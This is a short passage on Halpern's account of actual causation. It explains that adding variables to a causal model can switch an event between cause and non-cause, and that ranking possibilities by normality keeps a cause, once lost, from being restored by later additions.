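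Adding detail to a model may not settle whether an event is a cause either. Halpern shows that the same event can switch endlessly between being a cause and not being one as we add variables, even if the relations among the original variables stay the same. These reversals require the new variables to take abnormal values. If we rank possibilities by normality and make suitable assumptions about the ranking, adding a variable can still turn a cause into a non-cause, but no later addition can turn it back.
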